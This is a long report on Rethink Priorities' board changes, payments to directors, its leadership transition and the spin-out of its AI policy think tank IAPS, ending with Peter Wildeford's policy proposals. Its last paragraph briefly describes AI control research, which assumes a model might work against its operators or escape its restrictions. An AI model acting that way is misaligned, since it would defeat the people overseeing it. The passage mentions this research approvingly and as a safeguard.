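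Another commenter doubted that such changes would have prevented anything like FTX. At Theranos, the blood-testing company that misled investors, an employee told a relative on the board about the fraud, and the relative ignored him. Bankman-Fried could also have appointed a board for show. The commenter thought that adding two or three outsiders to a board of four was a drastic step, suitable after serious misconduct or a major change of direction, and that it could drive away executives. An outside director might also stop RP from helping a new think tank that competed with it, even if the help would do more good overall.

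Gooen agreed that another organisation's board would have struggled to fix FTX. But he thought more alert boards at the groups that worked closely with FTX might have seen the need for caution and acted on it. He described a board as the chief executive's boss. Its power is limited in practice because dismissing a chief executive is so difficult, but he believed a good board can still help prevent corruption and choose a successor when necessary.

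Gooen's more modest claim fits RP's case. In August 2022, RP's managers had already considered the possibility of losing FTX's money, so they did not need a board to discover the risk. Without having to detect fraud, a board with more time could have asked why three teams still relied on that money, or whether RP should warn others. It is harder to judge whether an outsider would have asked these questions sooner than Gooen, Bond or Meyer Shorb.

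### Who joined and who left

The table shows the board as listed in Rethink Priorities' tax filings for 2022 and 2023, on its *Our Team* page in April 2024, and on its page of staff and directors in April 2026. The tax filings can include people who served for only part of the year.

| Director | 2022 | 2023 | April 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Davis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
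| Ozzie Gooen | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Cameron Meyer Shorb | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Vicky Bond | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Niel Bowerman | – | Yes | – | – |
| Elysha Png | – | Yes, paid | Yes | – |
| JueYan Zhang | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Abi Olvera | – | Yes, paid | Yes | Yes |
| Nikolai Vetr | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, president |
| Tim Shavers | – | – | – | Yes, secretary |
| Asheem Singh | – | – | – | Yes, treasurer |
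| Kirsty Henderson | – | – | – | Yes |
| Konstantin Sietzy | – | – | – | Yes |
| Daniel Stein | – | – | – | Yes |

RP appears to have filled both paid seats in 2023. Png received $12,079 that year and Olvera received $10,698, while the other new directors received nothing. Vetr took over the title of president, which Davis held in the earlier filings.

Some of the new directors brought the outside experience that Jason had recommended. Olvera had been a US diplomat for more than seven years, Png managed operations at an education start-up and Vetr was a computational biologist at Stanford University. Some also had ties to organizations close to RP. Vetr sat on the board of Wild Animal Initiative, which Meyer Shorb ran. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, chaired the investment committee of Founders Pledge, one of RP's funders, although such a committee does not necessarily choose grants.

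Only one of the four directors in office when the search began, Davis, was still on the board in 2026. He had become sole chief executive in 2024, as Rethink Priorities announced, and the board oversees him in that role.

### Payments and conflicts of interest

In 2024 RP paid three directors a total of $21,143 for consulting or other specialised work beyond their board duties, slightly less than it paid two directors in 2023. A larger potential conflict involved an unpaid director who worked full-time for an organisation that had service contracts with RP. RP paid that organisation $357,351 in 2024. The audit discloses the arrangement but doesn't name the director or the organisation.

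Rethink Priorities reported eight voting directors in its 2024 tax return and counted four as independent. Davis could not be one of the four because RP employed him. If all three directors who received fees were still serving at the end of the year, only half of the board was unpaid, short of the unpaid majority RP described in 2022. But the fees cover the whole year and the return counts directors at year-end, so one of the three may have left by then.

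Gooen's position raised a different problem, because RP became the fiscal sponsor of QURI, the institute he led. The 2024 tax return lists QURI as a sponsored project, and RP held $51,365 for it at the end of that year. QURI had also received $200,000 from the Future Fund in 2022 to develop a programming language for estimates. Gooen had also joined the board of Rethink Charity, RP's former sponsor.

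Gooen had left RP's board by April 2024. RP's 2022 audit does not list any restricted money for QURI, so the sponsorship probably began in 2023 or 2024. It could have overlapped with the end of his term, but the filings do not show whether it did.

RP reported a conflict-of-interest policy and annual disclosures in its 2020 tax return, which is reproduced on the website Civic Intelligence. Such policies usually require directors to declare an interest and stay out of the decision. The list of RP's transactions with related parties in its 2024 audit does not include QURI, as one would expect if Gooen had left before that year began.

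## From two chief executives to one, and Wildeford's move to AI policy

Davis and Wildeford ran RP together for six years and divided the work by subject. According to RP's April 2024 team page, Davis managed the animal welfare and global health research, and Wildeford managed longtermism and surveys. Davis also led research and strategy for the whole organisation.

Davis and Wildeford were co-chief executives, but of the two, only Davis appears on the board lists for 2022, 2023 and April 2024. The board evaluates senior managers, so Davis sat on the body that judged Wildeford's work as well as his own. It isn't clear whether he stepped out of the discussions about either of them.

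### How the AI work left RP's departments

The team that RP relaunched as IAPS in 2023 studied AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and agreements that could make AI development safer. According to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS's mission was to reduce the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It would do long research projects, write briefings for decision-makers who needed quick answers, and bring more people into the field.

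RP was also dropping most of its other longtermist work. In comments on his EA Forum profile that appear to date from 2023, Wildeford said RP had chosen to put nearly all of its longtermist effort into AI because it considered the risk from AI unusually large and urgent, even compared with other threats to humanity's survival. This left nobody at RP working on civilisational resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from a catastrophe. He said RP would revisit the decision in future years and did not expect other organisations to copy it.

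He also said it had become harder for RP to keep up and to contribute anything new, because AI had become a mainstream subject within a year. Many more people wanted advice about it, but many more researchers were offering it.

The Existential Security department, which Zhang's General Longtermism team had become, moved too. A reader of RP's 2023 summary noticed that this department and the AI governance team were no longer on RP's staff list, and asked whether sponsored projects would now do all of the work. An RP staff member replied that both teams were working "under a new banner" that suited RP's aims better. The Worldview Investigations team would continue to study AI inside RP, while Special Projects supported more than 50 people on AI projects elsewhere. RP helped those groups with fundraising, communications and strategy. The staff member did not name the new banner, but for the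 AI governance team it was evidently IAPS.

The 50 people on AI projects were a large group compared with RP's 72 permanent staff at the end of 2023, even if the two counts overlap. By April 2024, RP's team page had no department for AI or longtermism. Wildeford's biography still listed him as in charge of longtermism, but of his subjects, only surveys still had a core department.

### The announcement of July 2024

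On 17 July 2024 Rethink Priorities announced that Davis was now its only chief executive. Wildeford would stay to work on AI projects and would continue as Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS. Rethink Priorities said it made the change because of its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI.

Growth is the least convincing of these. The announcement noted that RP had grown from two researchers to more than 60 staff, and Nikolai Vetr, the board's president, said the new structure reflected that growth. An organisation of 60 may well need clearer lines of authority than two founders do, but RP already had 58 permanent staff at the end of 2022 and kept two chief executives for another year and a half. Its spending outside Special Projects was also flat between 2023 and 2024.

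The other two reasons fit the timing better. Most of the AI work had moved to IAPS and the sponsored projects, and Wildeford wanted to follow it. He said the change would let him focus on areas where he felt "best suited to have an impact". As sole chief executive, Davis would run an organisation made up mostly of departments he already managed.

Vetr said the board was confident that both men were ideally suited to their new roles. He did not say who had proposed the change, whether the board had voted on it, or whether it had considered anyone else. These details matter more than usual because Davis, who gained sole control, was also a director. The announcement also left out what Wildeford's AI projects at RP would be and who would take over the survey work.

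The announcement contains no sign of a quarrel. Rethink Priorities posted a shorter version on the EA Forum. Nobody commented, although forum readers had argued at length about RP's management only months before.

### Davis's team

Davis's first full year as sole chief executive was 2025. That autumn, RP told donors that it had been through several leadership transitions and that a few staff had taken extended leave. Carolyn Footitt became the permanent chief operating officer. In April 2024 she was chief of staff to her predecessor, Rachel Martinez. Kieran Greig, who was RP's chief strategy analyst at that time, has since become president, a staff post separate from Vetr's presidency of the board. All three of RP's top executives were therefore on its leadership team before Wildeford stepped down.

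They also had to prepare for IAPS to leave. RP planned to make it a fully separate entity in 2026, because both organisations thought they could achieve more apart. One reason was that IAPS needed different operational support from the rest of RP. The preparations, together with changes in US compliance rules, put extra demands on RP's operations staff.

Until the separation, RP's core budget excluded IAPS's spending, but its list of research outputs for 2025 included IAPS's work. Dividing the core budget by the number of outputs therefore understates the cost of each one.

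### A new AI team

While IAPS prepared to leave, RP planned to start its AI Strategy team in 2026. The team would look for gaps in the work on AI safety and governance, advise people who could fill them, and help start new projects. It had barely begun by September 2025, when it held $15,000 and expected to spend $25,000 that year. RP wanted $270,000 as base funding for the team and $525,000 to run it at full scale.

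A reader of the plans asked why RP had let its AI team leave if it now wanted another. RP replied that IAPS concentrated on policy in Washington, which left plenty of other AI work to do. RP thought it might be better placed than others to start new groups and explore new research questions about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

This is a reasonable case for starting new groups, since RP has supported such groups for years through Special Projects. The case for more research is weaker, because RP also wanted the team to inform "critical policy and strategic choices", which is close to what IAPS does. The two organisations can usefully study the same field, but they may end up asking the same funders for money.

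### IAPS since 2024

IAPS took longer than RP to settle its leadership. Wildeford was its Chief Advisory Executive, and Zoe Williams was an acting co-director in April 2025, according to IAPS's *Zoe Williams* page. Later that year, IAPS announced Jenny Marron as its permanent executive director in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. Marron had joined in October 2024 as director of policy and engagement, after working at the White House National Security Council and the State Department. Williams became managing director, responsible for daily operations, and Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer, with a say over long-term plans and research priorities.

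By June 2026 IAPS had also hired Leigh Nolan to direct its policy work. Nolan had spent 14 years in national security posts in the US government, most recently at the Defense Department, according to IAPS's *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*. Marron and Nolan brought government experience that RP's own researchers mostly lacked.

Open Philanthropy paid for much of this growth. Its *Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support* lists an award of $2,916,898, probably from January 2024, for salaries, running costs and researcher training. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024) lists a second award of $828,049 for the same purposes. Together they come to $3.7 million, in addition to the general grant of January 2024 that covered both RP and IAPS.

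The $2.4 million that Good Ventures paid for IAPS was probably part of this money. If so, the awards add about $1.3 million to Open Philanthropy's known support for RP between 2021 and 2024, and raise the minimum share of RP's revenue that came from Open Philanthropy from 30% to about 32%.

Jaan Tallinn also supported IAPS. Longterm Wiki's *General support of The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* puts his 2025 contribution through the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $272,000, plus $300,000 in matching funds. RP received the money on IAPS's behalf.

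IAPS accepts money only from nonprofit funders and individuals, and it refuses any gift that it thinks might compromise its independence. This policy keeps AI developers from paying for research on how governments should regulate them, but it does not limit how much IAPS can take from one foundation.

The separation had not happened by April 2026, nearly two years after the founders divided their roles. IAPS's *Governance* page still described RP as its fiscal sponsor, with RP's operations staff supporting it and RP's board overseeing it. Davis sat on that board and so still helped oversee the think tank Wildeford had co-founded.

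It is unclear whether IAPS has become independent since then. Its home page in November 2026, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, does not mention RP, but think tanks often leave their fiscal sponsors off their home pages. The page describes IAPS as a nonpartisan think tank working on the security of frontier AI, access to computing power, and international strategy. One featured proposal concerns foreign customers who rent advanced American chips over the internet instead of buying them.

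### Wildeford's work in Washington

As Chief Advisory Executive, Wildeford presented AI safety as compatible with American interests. When Marron joined in 2024, he described the goal in IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Welcomes Jennifer Marron* as promoting "safety, security, innovation, and American competitiveness". IAPS took the same position in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended ways to increase confidence in American AI, keep rival countries from gaining an edge and leave room to adjust policy as AI develops.

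Under his own name he wrote more about what could go wrong. After a congressional hearing on AI, he described three connected problems, quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*: the United States was competing with China for economic and military advantage; any country that built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might lose control of it; and AI could put very large numbers of people out of work. The first problem makes the second harder to solve, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason to move faster than is safe.

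Restricting China's access to advanced chips could ease that conflict by preserving an American lead without requiring American companies to hurry. Wildeford supports such export controls. In August 2025 he argued on his Substack newsletter, *The Power Law*, that the Chinese firms Z.ai and Huawei were not defeating the controls, and that loosening them would give up America's technological advantage.

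In September 2025 Wildeford reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He wrote in the review's subtitle that anyone "not at least a little doomy about AI" wasn't paying attention. On Bluesky (*Peter Wildeford*, 2025), he wrote that scaling AI up to superintelligence carried serious dangers, and that the AI companies' overconfidence mattered most. He was less alarmed in other posts. He called OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, a small step for intelligence that would mainly benefit everyday users.

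His reputation as a forecaster gives these opinions some weight. He has ranked among the top 20 on Metaculus, a website where people predict events and are scored on their accuracy. But while still co-chief executive, he admitted that institutions rarely use forecasts to make decisions. He thought the hard part was asking the right question early enough, and that many proposed forecasting systems were expensive and too elaborate. He still wanted experts to put numbers on their beliefs and be judged on their accuracy.

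In December 2025, Wildeford discussed the risks from AI on *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme. In a discussion of MartinBerlin's *Peter Wildeford featured on the Daily Show about the risks from AI* (2025), he said that he had not seen the script, but that the crew filmed many takes and he adapted as they went.

Wildeford's Bluesky profile still listed IAPS as his employer in November 2025. By 29 April 2026 he was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* (2026). The network seeks bipartisan support for policies to prepare the United States for superintelligence. He had moved from a think tank that mainly publishes research to a group that mainly does advocacy.

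He may have kept a role at IAPS for a time. In June 2026 IAPS's *Peter Wildeford* profile still listed him as Chief Strategy Officer, though the page may have been out of date. By November his biography on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors, listed founding IAPS among his previous work and did not mention RP. None of these 2026 biographies lists a current post at RP.

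On the podcast, Wildeford argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. Those who call it normal expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adjust. Someone who rejects that view will want governments to prepare before the most serious problems arrive, and the projects he proposed on MATS's *Peter Wildeford* page are such preparations.

In one exercise, a fellow imagines that the president has called an emergency meeting about superintelligence and needs advice. The fellow picks two or three questions, such as how far ahead China is or what inspectors could verify in 30 days, and answers them in a short memo. The fellow must state a level of confidence for each answer, much as Wildeford had recommended for experts in general.

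Another project would design an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The law protects the wreckage of a crashed plane, and investigators can compel people to hand over evidence. But Wildeford wrote that when an AI system goes wrong, any investigation depends on the consent of the company being investigated. A fellow would study the powers of existing safety agencies and work out what an AI incident law could borrow from them.

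His other two proposals concern what happens inside AI companies. One is a government strategy to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, from theft by the most capable foreign states. He cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that no leading company could yet withstand such an attack. The other would turn research on AI control into rules the government could enforce. Researchers in this field assume that a model might work against its operators, so they monitor its actions, keep logs it cannot alter, and test whether it can escape its restrictions.
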